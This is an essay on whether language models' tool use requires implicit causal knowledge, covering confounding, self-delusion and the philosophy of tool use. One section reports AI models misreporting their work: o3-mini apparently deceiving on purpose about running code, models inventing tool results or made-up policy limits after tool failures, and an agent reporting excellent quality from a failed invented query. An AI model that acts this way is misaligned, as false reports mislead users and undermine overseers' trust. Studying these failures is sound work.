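# Tool use by language models and whether it requires an implicit knowledge of causality

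## Tool calls, passive training and causal terms

A language model is a program that computes, from a given text, how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is. Tool use means connecting the model to other software that carries out some of the model's output as commands, such as searching the web, querying a database, refunding a customer or restarting a server. A tool call performs an action, and the model then reads the result. This looks like a small experiment, and experiments are the usual way to find out what causes what.

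A language model, however, learns most of what it knows by predicting text that people have already written, without changing anything in the world. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) noted that models with purely passive training were already succeeding at tool use, although one might assume that tool use, being active, "requires some knowledge of causality". Any such knowledge would be implicit, because nobody writes a theory of causes into the model. It would have to lie in the model's numerical parameters and show in its behavior.

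### The tool-call loop

A *tool call* is text that a model outputs and a program executes. The result is then added to the model's input. Suppose a company has connected a model to its servers, and an employee types that the web shop is down. A tool call might then run as follows.

1. The company's application sends the model the employee's message together with a description of each available tool: a name such as `restart_server`, a sentence on its purpose, and the arguments it takes, in this case the name of a server. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, these descriptions go into the model's instructions in a syntax familiar from its training.
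2. The model emits a short structured text containing the tool's name and the argument "shop-2". So far nothing has happened to the server.
3. The application recognises the text as a request and runs the matching code, which restarts shop-2.
4. The application appends the code's output, perhaps a line reporting that shop-2 is answering again, and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. The model continues from the longer text, either with another call, which sends the loop back to step 3, or with a final reply to the employee.

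Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same loop for the Claude models. The model never runs anything itself, and for a tool that a customer has defined, it receives only the description and the result, not the code. Its parameters don't change during the loop, so a result can influence the next step only as part of the *context*, the model's current input text.

### Passive and interactive training

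*Passive training* is learning to predict recorded data, with no influence on what the data contain. The main case is pretraining on an enormous body of web pages, books and code. At each position, the model assigns a probability p to the token that comes next, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to lower a penalty called the loss, equal to −log p. With natural logarithms, the loss is 1.61 when the model gives the actual token a probability of 0.2, and 0.22 when it gives 0.8. Over many examples, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data.

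*Behavioural cloning* is passive training to predict an expert's recorded actions. The learner gets situations paired with the action the expert took in each, treats that action as the right answer, and cannot try others. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that ordinary next-token prediction has the same form, with the preceding text as the situation and the next token as the action. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) classes supervised fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training on chosen examples, as behavioural cloning.

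For tool use, those examples are recorded sessions. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes training examples that keep successive tool calls together as complete sessions. Only the tokens of the assistant's responses count towards the loss, so the results of the calls are in the model's input, but this stage does not train the model to predict them.

*Interactive training* is learning from the results of the model's own actions. It is usually reinforcement learning, which makes actions more probable if they led to a high reward. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, to control a simulated robot by writing Python code. The model reasoned, called the Python tool, received text and images back, and repeated this until the episode ended. Training compared each episode's reward with those of the other episodes in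 its group of eight, then raised or lowered the probability of every token the model had generated in that episode. The researchers supplied no demonstrations.

Behavioural cloning data can never include the outcome of a step that no expert took, but a model in interactive training can take that step and observe the outcome. Developers often combine the two methods. Anthropic reports that it optimised Claude on thousands of successful sessions with standard tools such as a shell and a text editor, though its page does not specify whether the training used imitation or reinforcement. Lampinen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that language models did the vast majority of their learning during passive pretraining.

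### A server to restart

An invented example shows how predicting a record can differ from predicting the effect of an action. Half of a company's server faults are minor and half are severe. The engineers can see how severe a fault is. They restart the server in 90% of minor cases and 10% of severe ones, and leave the rest for repair by hand. A restart cures 90% of minor faults and 20% of severe faults. The log records whether an engineer restarted the server and whether the restart cured the fault, but not how severe the fault was.

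A *causal graph* represents such a situation with variables and with arrows that run from cause to effect, without loops. This graph has three arrows: severity → restart, because the engineers act on what they see; severity → recovery; and restart → recovery. The graph together with its probabilities makes a *causal model*, which is enough to predict the result of any intervention on the variables. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) suggests thinking of a causal model as a short program that generates the data step by step. For the servers the program has three lines:

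- Severity: minor or severe, with probability 1/2 each.
- Restart: yes with probability 0.9 if the fault is minor, 0.1 if it is severe.
- Recovery after a restart: yes with probability 0.9 if the fault is minor, 0.2 if it is severe.

An *intervention*, written do(restart = yes), sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In the program, this intervention replaces the restart line with a plain "yes" and leaves the other lines alone. In the graph, it deletes the arrow from severity to restart. Looking up restarts in the log, by contrast, leaves the whole program unchanged and selects the cases in which the restart line happened to come out as "yes".

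The two operations give different answers because severity is a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. If restarts were useless and minor faults cleared up by themselves, recoveries would still be more common after restarts, because minor faults get most of the restarts. Definitions of the word vary, but severity meets both of the following. *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) starts from the traditional conception, in which a confounder is a variable associated with both the treatment and the outcome. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a confounder must be a cause of the outcome, be associated with the treatment, and not be a consequence of the treatment.

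Here is what happens to 1,000 faults.

| Severity | Faults | Engineers restart | Of these, recover | Recover if every server gets a restart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | 500 | 450 | 405 | 450 |
| Severe | 500 | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 415 (83%) | 550 (55%) |

The log shows recovery after 83% of restarts, while restarting regardless of severity would cure 55% of faults. In symbols, with s standing for the severity:

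P(recovery | restart) = Σₛ P(recovery | restart, s) × P(s | restart) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.83

P(recovery | do(restart)) = Σₛ P(recovery | restart, s) × P(s) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55

Both calculations use the same cure rates but weight them differently. Minor faults make up 90% of the cases that engineers chose to restart, but only half of all faults. The calculation that gives 55% uses what *Patterns, predictions, and actions* calls the adjustment formula. An analyst can use this formula to work out the effect of an intervention from records alone, if they contain the confounder.

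This log does not contain it, and a reader could not detect the omission from the log's figures. A second company's log would look the same if all its faults were alike, its engineers tossed a coin to decide whether to restart, and a restart cured 83% of faults. At that company, restarting after every fault really would cure 83% of them.

The log of the first company is *observational data*, a record of a system in which nobody set the variables from outside. The engineers who restarted servers were part of that system, because the severity of the fault drove their choices. *Interventional data* record what happened after someone set a variable from outside. If the first company's engineers had tossed a coin for each fault to decide whether to restart, they would have restarted about 250 servers of each kind and cured 225 + 50 = 275 out of 500, which is 55%. The distinction depends only on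 how the data arose, so passive training can include interventional data, as Lampinen and colleagues emphasise.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie call them seeing, doing and imagining. Association questions are about what one observation indicates about another, such as how likely a recovery is given that the log shows a restart (83%). Intervention questions are about what will happen if someone acts, such as how likely a recovery is if someone restarts regardless of severity (55%).

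A counterfactual question asks what would have happened if something had been done differently. For example, if an engineer left a server for repair by hand, would a restart have cured it? The engineer's decision is evidence that the fault was severe. Of the 500 servers that were not restarted, 450 had severe faults and 50 had minor ones. Restarts would have cured 90 of the severe faults and 45 of the minor ones, or 27% of the total. No experiment can check the answer for a particular server, because nobody can both restart it and leave it alone. The 27% also explains why the other two figures differ. The log contains restart results only for the group in which restarts do well, where the cure rate is 83%, while 55% is the average of 83% and 27%.

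Restarts help on average, but observational figures can also favor an action that is harmful on average. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example. Among patients who take a certain drug, 74% survive, against 32% of those who do not take it. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% would if nobody did. Doctors in the example prescribe the drug mainly to patients with a symptom that only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop, and the drug harms patients without that resistance. It would have saved about 2% of the patients who died without taking it. The paper also contains a theorem that answers at one level of Pearl's hierarchy almost never settle questions at a higher level.

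Pearl and Mackenzie apply the levels to tool users as well as to questions. They place early humans with tools on the level of intervention if those humans planned their actions rather than merely imitating others. They place the learning machines of their day on the level of association, because passively collected data, however much there is, cannot answer a question about an intervention without a causal model. This seems to place language models on the level of association too, since they get much of their skill with tools from imitation.

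Suppose a model is trained on the first company's log. If it assigns probability p to recovery after a restart, its average loss on those entries is −0.83 log p − 0.17 log(1 − p), which reaches its minimum of 0.46 at p = 0.83. Predicting 0.55 gives a loss of 0.63, so training on the log pushes the model away from 0.55, even though that is the correct probability to use when acting.

Real training data can have this structure. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models of the GPT-3 family on Microsoft's records of cloud incidents, including 5,455 examples of the steps engineers took to limit the damage. The models' input was the title and summary recorded when someone reported the incident. The engineers could also question that person and look through telemetry and logs before they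 chose a step. What they learned has the same role here as severity, because it influenced the recorded step, and presumably the step's chance of working, but was not in the models' input.

The model that learned from the company's log could be given a restart tool and have to handle each new fault without knowing its severity. It can restart the server or page a technician, who fixes 70% of faults of either kind. Based on the 83% figure, it should restart the server every time, which would cure only 55% of faults, whereas based on the 55% figure it should page the technician. The model needs the 55% figure to use the tool well, but passively predicting the log seems to teach it the 83% figure. Does a language model that uses tools competently have something like the 55% figure, and if so, where did it get it?

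## Is a tool call an intervention?

A model with a restart tool needs the 55% figure only if its restarts are interventions, meaning that the severity of a fault does not influence whether the model restarts the server. The engineers' restarts in the log were not interventions, because severity did influence them. The model's restarts seem to be interventions, since the model cannot see the severity. But many other tool calls change nothing outside the conversation, and it is less clear what the model would be intervening on when it makes them.

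### What tool calls change

| Kind of call | Example | What it changes in the world | What its result depends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing | Multiply two numbers with a calculator | Nothing | The arguments |
| Reading | Search the web, query a database | Almost nothing | The arguments and the present state of the source |
| Writing | Edit a file, send a message, delete a record | The file, the inbox, the database | The arguments and the response of the system |
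| Testing | Run a program to see what fails | The conditions of the trial, often only in a copy | The behavior of the system under those conditions |

Every tool call changes the text that the model processes next, and in that limited sense it is an intervention. A computing call changes nothing else. If a model uses a calculator to compute 17 × 23, for example, the only effect is that 391 is added to its context.

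A reading call also doesn't change the world, apart from traces such as an entry in an access log. What the model finds is an observation, but it depends partly on the arguments the model chose, and this can mislead the model. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent, built on the open model Qwen3-32B, that answered questions about a manufacturing plant. When a user asked about defects at the bonding station, the agent queried the database for BOND-1, a station name it had invented. The query returned zero rows because the plant had no station of that name, and the agent reported that the station's quality was excellent.

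Tool calls that write are interventions in the full sense, because they set variables outside the conversation. Restarting a server is one example. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) mentions sending messages, transferring funds and deleting records.

A testing call changes something to learn from the outcome. Suppose a model changes one line of a program, reruns the tests and finds that a failure has gone. If nothing else differed between the two runs, the edit removed the failure. This is a small experiment, usually run on a copy of the program, where mistakes do little harm. A call can't be classified by the tool's name alone, because a test suite that writes to the live customer database is also a writing tool.

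### Predicting a restart and making one

A model trained on the log does the same calculation whether it predicts an engineer's next step or takes a step of its own. Without information about severity, it gives a restart a probability of 0.5, because engineers restarted the server after half of the faults. A researcher can compare this prediction with what the engineer did, or an application can draw "restart" with that probability and execute it. A restart adds the same text to the context in both cases. But an engineer's restart means that the fault is probably minor, while a restart the model drew at random gives no information about the fault.

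Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, isolated this problem in a game they call prize-or-frog. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew beforehand. Then the model has to choose. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 and draws one of them, say box 1. With t standing for the box that really holds the prize, there are two ways to predict what comes next:

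P(prize | box 1) = Σₜ P(prize | t, box 1) × P(t | box 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

P(prize | do(box 1)) = Σₜ P(prize | t, box 1) × P(t) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

The first line conditions on the choice of box, as ordinary prediction does. Since the expert never opened the wrong box, the model assigns probability 1 to finding a prize, and it would have done the same after drawing box 2. The second line treats the choice as an intervention, which leaves the probabilities for the prize's location unchanged and gives the correct answer of 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call the error in the first line *self-delusion*, in which a model treats its own action as evidence about the hidden state of the world.

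The same thing happens with the server. A model that restarts it blindly and then conditions on the restart gives a minor fault a probability of (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9, although the right probability is still 0.5.

To see whether the result of the restart corrects the mistake, suppose the restart fails and the model tries again. Suppose also that engineers in the log restart at the same rates on every attempt, and that the cure rates stay the same. The model's probability that the fault is minor then changes as follows.

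| | Own restarts taken as evidence | Own restarts taken as interventions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any restart | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one failed restart | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| After two | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| After ten | 0.76 | below 0.001 |

Engineers are nine times as likely to restart a server with a minor fault as one with a severe fault, so each restart that the model takes as evidence multiplies the odds of a minor fault by 9. A restart is eight times as likely to fail if the fault is severe (80% against 10%), so each failure divides the odds by 8. Every failed restart therefore makes the deluded model slightly more confident that the fault is minor.

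Ortega and colleagues demonstrated this kind of persistence with a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among several options ("arms") with unknown chances of a reward. The best of five arms gave a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert that the model imitated chose the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. In three runs of twenty rounds, a model that conditioned on its own choices settled on a wrong arm twice. In three runs in which the model treated its choices as interventions, it ended up choosing mostly the best arm every time. Six runs are weak evidence by themselves, but the difference follows from the probabilities. Conditioning on a choice multiplies the odds that the chosen arm is the best one, compared with any other arm, by 6. Getting no reward only divides those odds by 3, so the model becomes more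 confident in an arm even when choosing it brings no reward.

### The prompt as a cause of the call

The prompt, the parameters and a random draw cause a model's output. One could object that nothing sets the output from outside, so a tool call is never an intervention.

This objection would also rule out the coin toss in the ideal experiment, because a coin's fall has physical causes. The toss serves its purpose because those causes have nothing to do with the severity of the fault. Ortega and colleagues state the condition in the same way: the action must be independent of the hidden state. A model's call depends on its context, on parameters that are the same for every fault, and on chance. Any influence of the severity on the call has to pass through the context, and the model can read the context. For the model, then, its own restart adds no evidence to what it has already read:

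P(minor | context, own restart) = P(minor | context)

The objection does hold for an observer who cannot see the context. Suppose every employee who reports a fault says how severe it is, and the model restarts the server only for minor faults. A log that lists the restarts and recoveries without the employees' messages would show a recovery rate of 90% and mislead an analyst just as the engineers' log does. A call is therefore an intervention given the full context, but it may be confounded for an analyst who lacks that context.

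The model itself can end up in the analyst's position. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex discard or compress old tool outputs and reasoning. If the application deletes a diagnostic result but keeps the record of the restart that the model based on it, the restart is good evidence of what the result was. A model that disregarded all its past actions would lose this evidence.

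A model should also infer the effects of its actions. After deleting a file, for example, it should expect the file to be gone. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined fast-food assistant that writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the correction that the menu is tacos, and soon returns to cheeseburgers. If the assistant had used a tool to put cheeseburgers on the menu, it would be justified in writing that they were there. The two cases differ in the direction of causation between the assistant's action and the menu. Ortega and colleagues stress that one cannot work out the effect of an intervention without knowing the causal structure.

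### When the error disappears, and two remedies

Self-delusion disappears when the context reveals all the hidden information the expert acted on. If an employee reports that the fault is minor, a restart has a 90% chance of success whether the model conditions on the restart or treats it as an intervention. Near-complete information makes the error small. Suppose an error message appears in 99% of minor faults and 1% of severe ones. After reading it, a model should give a minor fault a probability of 0.990, and wrongly treating its own restart as further evidence raises this only to 0.999. The error also disappears if the experts' choices never depended on anything hidden, as when engineers decide by tossing a coin.

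This suggests that the size of the problem varies with the kind of work. The record of a programming session often contains the files, error messages and test results, which are most of what the programmer acted on. The cloud incident records that Ahmed and colleagues used leave out more of what the engineers knew, so the risk of self-delusion is greater.

As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose training with two kinds of signal. The model learns to predict observations from what actually happened, which they call factual teaching. For actions they use counterfactual teaching, which works as follows:

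1. The model assigns probabilities to what an expert would do next.
2. It draws an action of its own from these probabilities. The session continues from that action.
3. An expert who can see the hidden state reveals what they would have done instead.
4. The loss depends on the probability that the model had given to the expert's choice. The model incurs no penalty for the action it drew.

In the restart example, suppose a blind restart has just failed. Only 11% of the remaining faults are minor, so an engineer who sees the severity would choose another restart in 0.11 × 0.9 + 0.89 × 0.1 = 19% of cases. Counterfactual teaching moves the model toward 19%. A model that learns from the log alone would learn to choose another restart in 52% of cases, because an engineer chose the first restart in the log, and 53% of the faults that remain after such a restart fails are minor.

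The log cannot supply the missing signal. If the model samples a restart where the engineer called for repair by hand, the log does not show what would have happened after a restart. The continuation of another session that began with a restart is no substitute, because that session probably concerned a minor fault. More data of the same kind would have the same gap. Ortega and colleagues therefore described learning to act from recordings alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about the hidden variable.

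Having an expert comment on every step is expensive. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, found that further training on the model's own attempts can be enough. Their experiment used a padlock with 15 switches and a secret code, part of which changed from game to game. They first trained a small model on games played by experts who knew the code. The model had no access to the changing part, but it predicted that its own moves would open the lock, as the experts' moves had. The researchers then trained it on its own games, with the failures labelled. Their measure of delusion, which compares the model's predictions of whether the lock will open with the true probabilities, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. This training corrected the model's predictions but did not give it the code, and it opened the lock about as often as before, in 16.3%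 of games before the training and 17.1% after.

### Language models and their own words

Self-delusion can also arise without tools. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that generates "Maxwell" as a guess at who wrote a research paper. The context then contains a statement that Maxwell is the author. People who name a paper's author in writing usually know who it is, so the model continues as though Maxwell were the author.

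There is good evidence that a model's own output influences what it does next. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked the model Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, and later let it change its answer. It did so in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when that answer was visible. The model had drawn the first answer from its own probabilities, so seeing it again provided no new evidence about the city. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the result to a drive for consistency with earlier commitments, but self-delusion would produce the same behavior.

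Huang and colleagues give an example that looks similar. A user asked for code that groups data with a method called UMAP, then for code that uses another method, t-SNE. The model carried over a distance measure that did not belong in the new code when its previous answer was in the context, but wrote correct code without that answer. In human-written programs, the choice of a distance measure is evidence about the data, and the model may have treated its own earlier choice as the same kind of evidence.

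Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, came closest to the bandit experiment of Ortega and colleagues. They filled the context with a history of random choices in which one action was repeated many times. The smallest Gemma 2 model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent action 96% of the time regardless of its reward. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this comes from supervised pretraining, since models trained by behavioural cloning have a similar habit. But the 27-billion-parameter version chose the most frequent action only 14% of the time, and instead preferred the action with the best reward so far. This greed can also make a model stick with a bad option, so persistence alone is a poor test for self-delusion. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, found that training models on bandit problems, by imitation or reinforcement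 learning, improved their overall results but made them more likely to stop exploring too early.

The hidden state can also be the writer's competence. A text with many mistakes probably has a careless author, so a good predictor should assign a higher probability to further mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more errors in long tasks after researchers insert errors into their earlier turns, and that larger models remain susceptible. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when all their earlier answers were wrong, presumably because they worked out each step afresh.

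Other results fit less well. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, inserted a yes or a no as a model's previous answer and measured how this changed its answer to a related question. For example, the first question might ask whether chess is a sport and the second whether it is physically demanding. The inserted answer affected the second answer in all 22 models. In one model, it shifted the second answer in the same direction for only 12% of question pairs when the model played a survey respondent, but for 81% when it played an assistant. If the model were simply treating its first answer as evidence about chess, the role should hardly matter. The experiment used only yes/no answers and no tools, so it is only weak evidence about tool calls.

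### Invented calls, results and reports

Researchers use "tool hallucination" for several different failures, and self-delusion explains some of them better than others. One is the invented call, which *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* defines as a call to a tool that does not exist, or to a real tool with arguments it does not accept. *StateMirror* (2026) confirmed 9,595 hallucinated calls in a sample of coding-agent sessions with about 120,800 actions. Because self-delusion is a wrong conclusion drawn from an action, it does not explain why a model chooses to make an invented call, and at most explains what the model does afterwards.

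The BOND-1 case contains both. The agent invented an identifier, then misread the empty result. In a controlled experiment with the same kind of tool, it invented 43% of identifiers over 72 calls. Engineers usually know the names of their stations, so when their query returns nothing, there are no recorded defects. A model that treats its own query like an engineer's would reach the same conclusion. This fits self-delusion closely, although the agent may simply have failed to consider that the name could be wrong. One could test this by showing a model the same empty result and varying whether the context attributes the query to the model or to an engineer. A model free of self-delusion should doubt its own query more than the engineer's.

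Invented tool results are harder to explain as self-delusion. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi and Kenzhebayev, 2026) tested a model on 1,024 tasks in which it had to call a tool that always returned something unusable. In 14.1% of responses, the model either stated a value that the tool's output could not support or declined by citing a policy or limitation that it had made up. Self-delusion may play some part, because recorded calls mostly succeed and a model could take its own call as a sign that a result exists. But here the failure was visible in the context, which should make self-delusion disappear. Adding an instruction to write a line before answering, stating whether the retrieval had succeeded, reduced the rate to 0.87%. The instruction gave the model no new information about the tool, so the model must often have had what it needed to recognise the failure and not used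 it. These cases resemble self-delusion, but their main cause seems to be different.

False reports of having run code are a mixed case. People who write that they ran a script and that it printed 4,217 have usually run it, outside the text. A model that imitates such reports can write the sentence without running anything. If it then relies on the number in its next steps, that would be self-delusion. In this account, the model is unaware that the report is false.

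Halstead and Westover describe a case in which the model apparently knew what it had and had not done. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for the result of a piece of code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They say that difficult requests like this often reveal intentional deception in the reasoning. A model that plans to claim work it has not done must know that it has not done it. Halstead and Westover suspect that OpenAI's training method produces this behavior, though they also list other hypotheses. When a model does not write out its reasoning, they say, it can be unclear whether the cause is hallucination, a tendency to please the user, or deliberate deception.

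Asking the model which of these it was would not help much. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found, across nine evaluations, that models' accounts of their own behavior mostly describe AI assistants in general. The application's record of executed calls can show whether any code ran, but not what the model took to be true when it reported the result.

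## What would count as implicit causal knowledge

A model with a restart tool could implicitly know that a blind restart works about 55% of the time, even if the number 0.55 appears nowhere in its parameters. It might state the figure when asked. A quantity inside the model might represent the figure and influence the output. Or the model might page the technician, as someone who knew the figure would, without ever mentioning it. A system can have knowledge in one of these forms and lack it in another.

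### Statements, internal states and choices

Causal statements are easy to collect but prove little. A system can repeat a causal sentence from its training text without being able to use it, a common criticism of language models. People can also use knowledge that they cannot put into words. In *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, Woodward (2007) assumes that hardly anyone without special training has the technical definition of an intervention in mind, but he finds considerable evidence that many people reason as the definition requires at least some of the time.

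One of his examples is an experiment by the psychologists David Lagnado and Steven Sloman. They told people that A causes B and that B causes C. Then they said either that someone had intervened to prevent B or that B had simply not happened. People thought A more likely when someone had intervened. This is correct, because the absence of B is evidence against A only if nobody prevented B. Implicit knowledge of interventions could consist in getting such cases right.

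The best-known example of knowledge in internal states is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues presented in 2022. Othello is a board game with 64 squares, in which each move places a disc and flips any opposing discs trapped between it and another disc of the same color. The researchers trained a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, to predict the next move from the earlier moves. The model was not given the board or the rules, but almost all the moves it predicted were legal.

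The researchers then trained separate small networks, called probes, to predict what was on each square from the model's internal activity. The probes made few errors, so the activity contained the position. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers altered the activity until a probe predicted a different disc on some square. The model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, even for positions that no legal game could reach. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the encoding was simpler than it had seemed. The model tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white.

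To keep track of the board, Othello-GPT has to compute how each move changes it. It therefore has an *action-effect model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Many papers call this a world model. But Othello is an easy case, because the list of moves completely determines the position. No hidden variable, like the severity of a server fault, affects the board, so the predicted board is the same whether the move was recorded or made by intervention.

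A system's choices can reveal knowledge even if it makes no statements and nobody can read its internals. A single choice is weak evidence, since a model might page the technician regardless of the success rates, but a pattern of choices is stronger. Suppose the technician's success rate is 50% on some days and 60% on others, and the model has access to each day's rate. If it restarts the server on the 50% days and pages the technician on the 60% days, it is acting on an estimate of the restart's success rate that lies between 50% and 60%. A model that relied on the log's 83% would restart the server every time. Under some conditions, a theorist can reconstruct a whole causal model from enough choices of this kind.

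### What there is to know about a tool

Suppose that most minor server faults are full memories, most severe ones are failing disks, and a restart works by clearing the memory. A system with a restart tool could then have three grades of knowledge:

- *Egocentric knowledge*: when I restart the server, the shop tends to come back.
- *General knowledge*: a restart tends to bring the shop back, whether I cause it, a technician does or a power cut does.
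- *Explanatory knowledge*: a restart brings the shop back because it clears the memory.

The term "egocentric" comes from Woodward, who calls a system's viewpoint "fully causal" when the system has the general knowledge described in the list. Between these two viewpoints, he places learners who recognise that other agents' actions have the same effects as their own, but not that events without any agent can also have those effects.

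Woodward takes an example from the primatologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call. An ape sees the wind shake a branch and a fruit fall. If the ape understood what had happened, it could shake the branch itself, or pull on a vine attached to the branch, even if it had never done so before. Tomasello and Call thought most primatologists would be astounded to see this. It was a thought experiment, and Woodward notes that nobody had run it.

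To succeed, the ape would have to separate the shaking of the branch from whatever caused it. Woodward contrasts this with a fused representation, in which an action and its outcome form a single unit. A learner with a fused representation knows only that a certain movement brings food. A learner that represents the shaking as a separate step can get the food by any means of shaking the branch, and can learn new means by watching.

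An animal learns from its own actions and may fail to use what it merely observes. A passively trained language model has the opposite difficulty, because it starts with records of what other people did and of events that nobody brought about, and has to apply them to its own tool calls. Egocentric knowledge is therefore not necessarily the easiest grade for it to reach.

This step would go wrong if a model applied the server log's 83% success rate to its own blind restarts, because it would only be copying a frequency. A model with general knowledge would instead carry over the separate cure rates for minor and severe faults, which are the same whoever restarts the server, and weight them by how often it expects to face each kind of fault. Its expected success rate could therefore differ from the log's.

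### Must a tool user know why the tool works?

Philosophers disagree about whether general knowledge is enough for causal understanding. The introduction to *Tool Use and Causal Cognition*, by its editors McCormack, Hoerl and Butterfill, compares several of their positions. Woodward's chapter in the volume, *A Philosopher Looks at Tool Use and Causal Understanding* (2011), distinguishes two ways of grasping a causal relation. A difference-making grasp is knowing how the effect would change if something changed the cause, and a geometrical-mechanical grasp is knowing the physical process that connects the two, such as a stick pushing a nut along a tube.

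Woodward counts both as causal knowledge and argues that either can exist without the other. Another contributor, John Campbell, describes someone who has learned that a gadget opens a set of curtains but has no idea how. This person has only a difference-making grasp. A young child, on the other hand, may notice that a tool is floppy but not take this into account when using it. Woodward suggests that some animals fail with tools because they do not connect the two kinds of knowledge, rather than because they lack one.

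Software tools have no levers or colliding parts, so a geometrical-mechanical grasp hardly applies to them. Knowing why a restart works must then mean knowing the intermediate steps and what makes a difference to each. For example, the restart clears the memory, and a server with free memory can answer requests. This agrees with Woodward's (2011) argument in *Mechanisms revisited* that mechanical conceptions of causation cannot replace difference-making ones in describing how a mechanism behaves. It also means that explanatory knowledge of a software tool consists of more general knowledge about smaller steps.

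Christopher Peacocke sets a higher standard. His "austere hypothesis" is that a user could use tools just by following rules of the form "To get G, do A". The rules can have conditions, such as "When the error message mentions memory, restart the server; when it mentions the disk, page the technician", and a user could combine them into solutions that look creative. Peacocke therefore denies that even ingenious tool use proves a grasp of causality. In his view, a user with that grasp also understands which properties explain the connection between the action and the result. Unlike a user who only has rules, such a user would be surprised to learn that the connection worked in some unexpected way.

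Campbell argues that intelligent tool use doesn't require reasoning of this kind. In his view, it is enough for awareness of properties such as weight and sharpness to directly guide how the user handles the tool. This standard might suit neural networks better than Peacocke's, because the right properties must control the behavior but the user needs no theory.

Studies of brain damage give the distinctions some support. McCormack and colleagues report that the neurologist Georg Goldenberg found patients who could still use familiar tools to some extent but had no insight into how to use new ones. Other patients had largely forgotten how to use familiar tools but could still work out mechanical problems. Some of the most severely impaired patients tried to cut a loaf by pressing the knife into it without sawing. Because either ability can survive when the other is damaged, skill with familiar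 tools is poor evidence of mechanical insight, at least in humans.

Pearl and Mackenzie make a similar distinction. In their view, tool users who plan their actions rather than copy them have reached the level of intervention, but they may still have no theory of the tool, and so not know why it works or what to do when it stops working. Knowing this requires counterfactual thinking, the third level.

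The condition about copying concerns where a skill came from, not what its user knows. A person may copy a technique and understand it later, or plan carefully from a false theory. If copying ruled out causal knowledge, we would have to conclude that language models lack it without testing them. It is more useful to treat copying as a rival explanation of a model's success, which a good test has to exclude.

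### A thermostat and a recipe

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools, until it closes a switch and turns on the heating. The thermostat can't put anything into words, but the bend of the strip is an internal state that tracks the temperature, and bending it with a finger turns on the heating. The thermostat therefore passes the same test as Othello-GPT, because a person can read its internal state and change its behavior by altering that state.

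The strip, however, tracks the temperature and not the effect of heating. If an electrician connects an air conditioner where the heater used to be, a cold room closes the switch, the air conditioner makes the room colder, and the switch stays closed. The thermostat does not have even egocentric knowledge. It works in a normal house because its designer knew that heaters warm rooms. A device that recorded the temperature after each use of the switch and reversed its rule when the room got colder would have egocentric knowledge.

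A person following a cake recipe can state every step, including the teaspoon of baking powder, and expects the cake to rise for anyone who does the same. This knowledge is general, and it came from the experiments of the recipe's author rather than their own. But if they have no baking powder, they may be stuck. Someone who knows that the powder makes the cake rise by producing gas could try baking soda and lemon juice instead.

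The recipe follower may also be unable to tell which steps matter. In an experiment by Horner and Whiten (2005), a person showed chimpanzees and young children how to get a reward out of a box, using some actions that helped and others that did nothing. When the box was transparent, making the useless actions obvious, the chimpanzees tended to leave them out, but the children kept copying them. Children still become far better tool users than chimpanzees, so copying useless steps doesn't show that a learner is incapable of understanding.

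### The trap tube

The trap tube is a standard test of whether animals understand their tools. It is a clear horizontal tube with a hole in the middle that leads to a trap. Food lies on one side of the hole, and the animal has a stick. If the animal pushes the food from the end farther from it, the food comes out at the other end, but if it pushes from the nearer end, the food falls into the trap.

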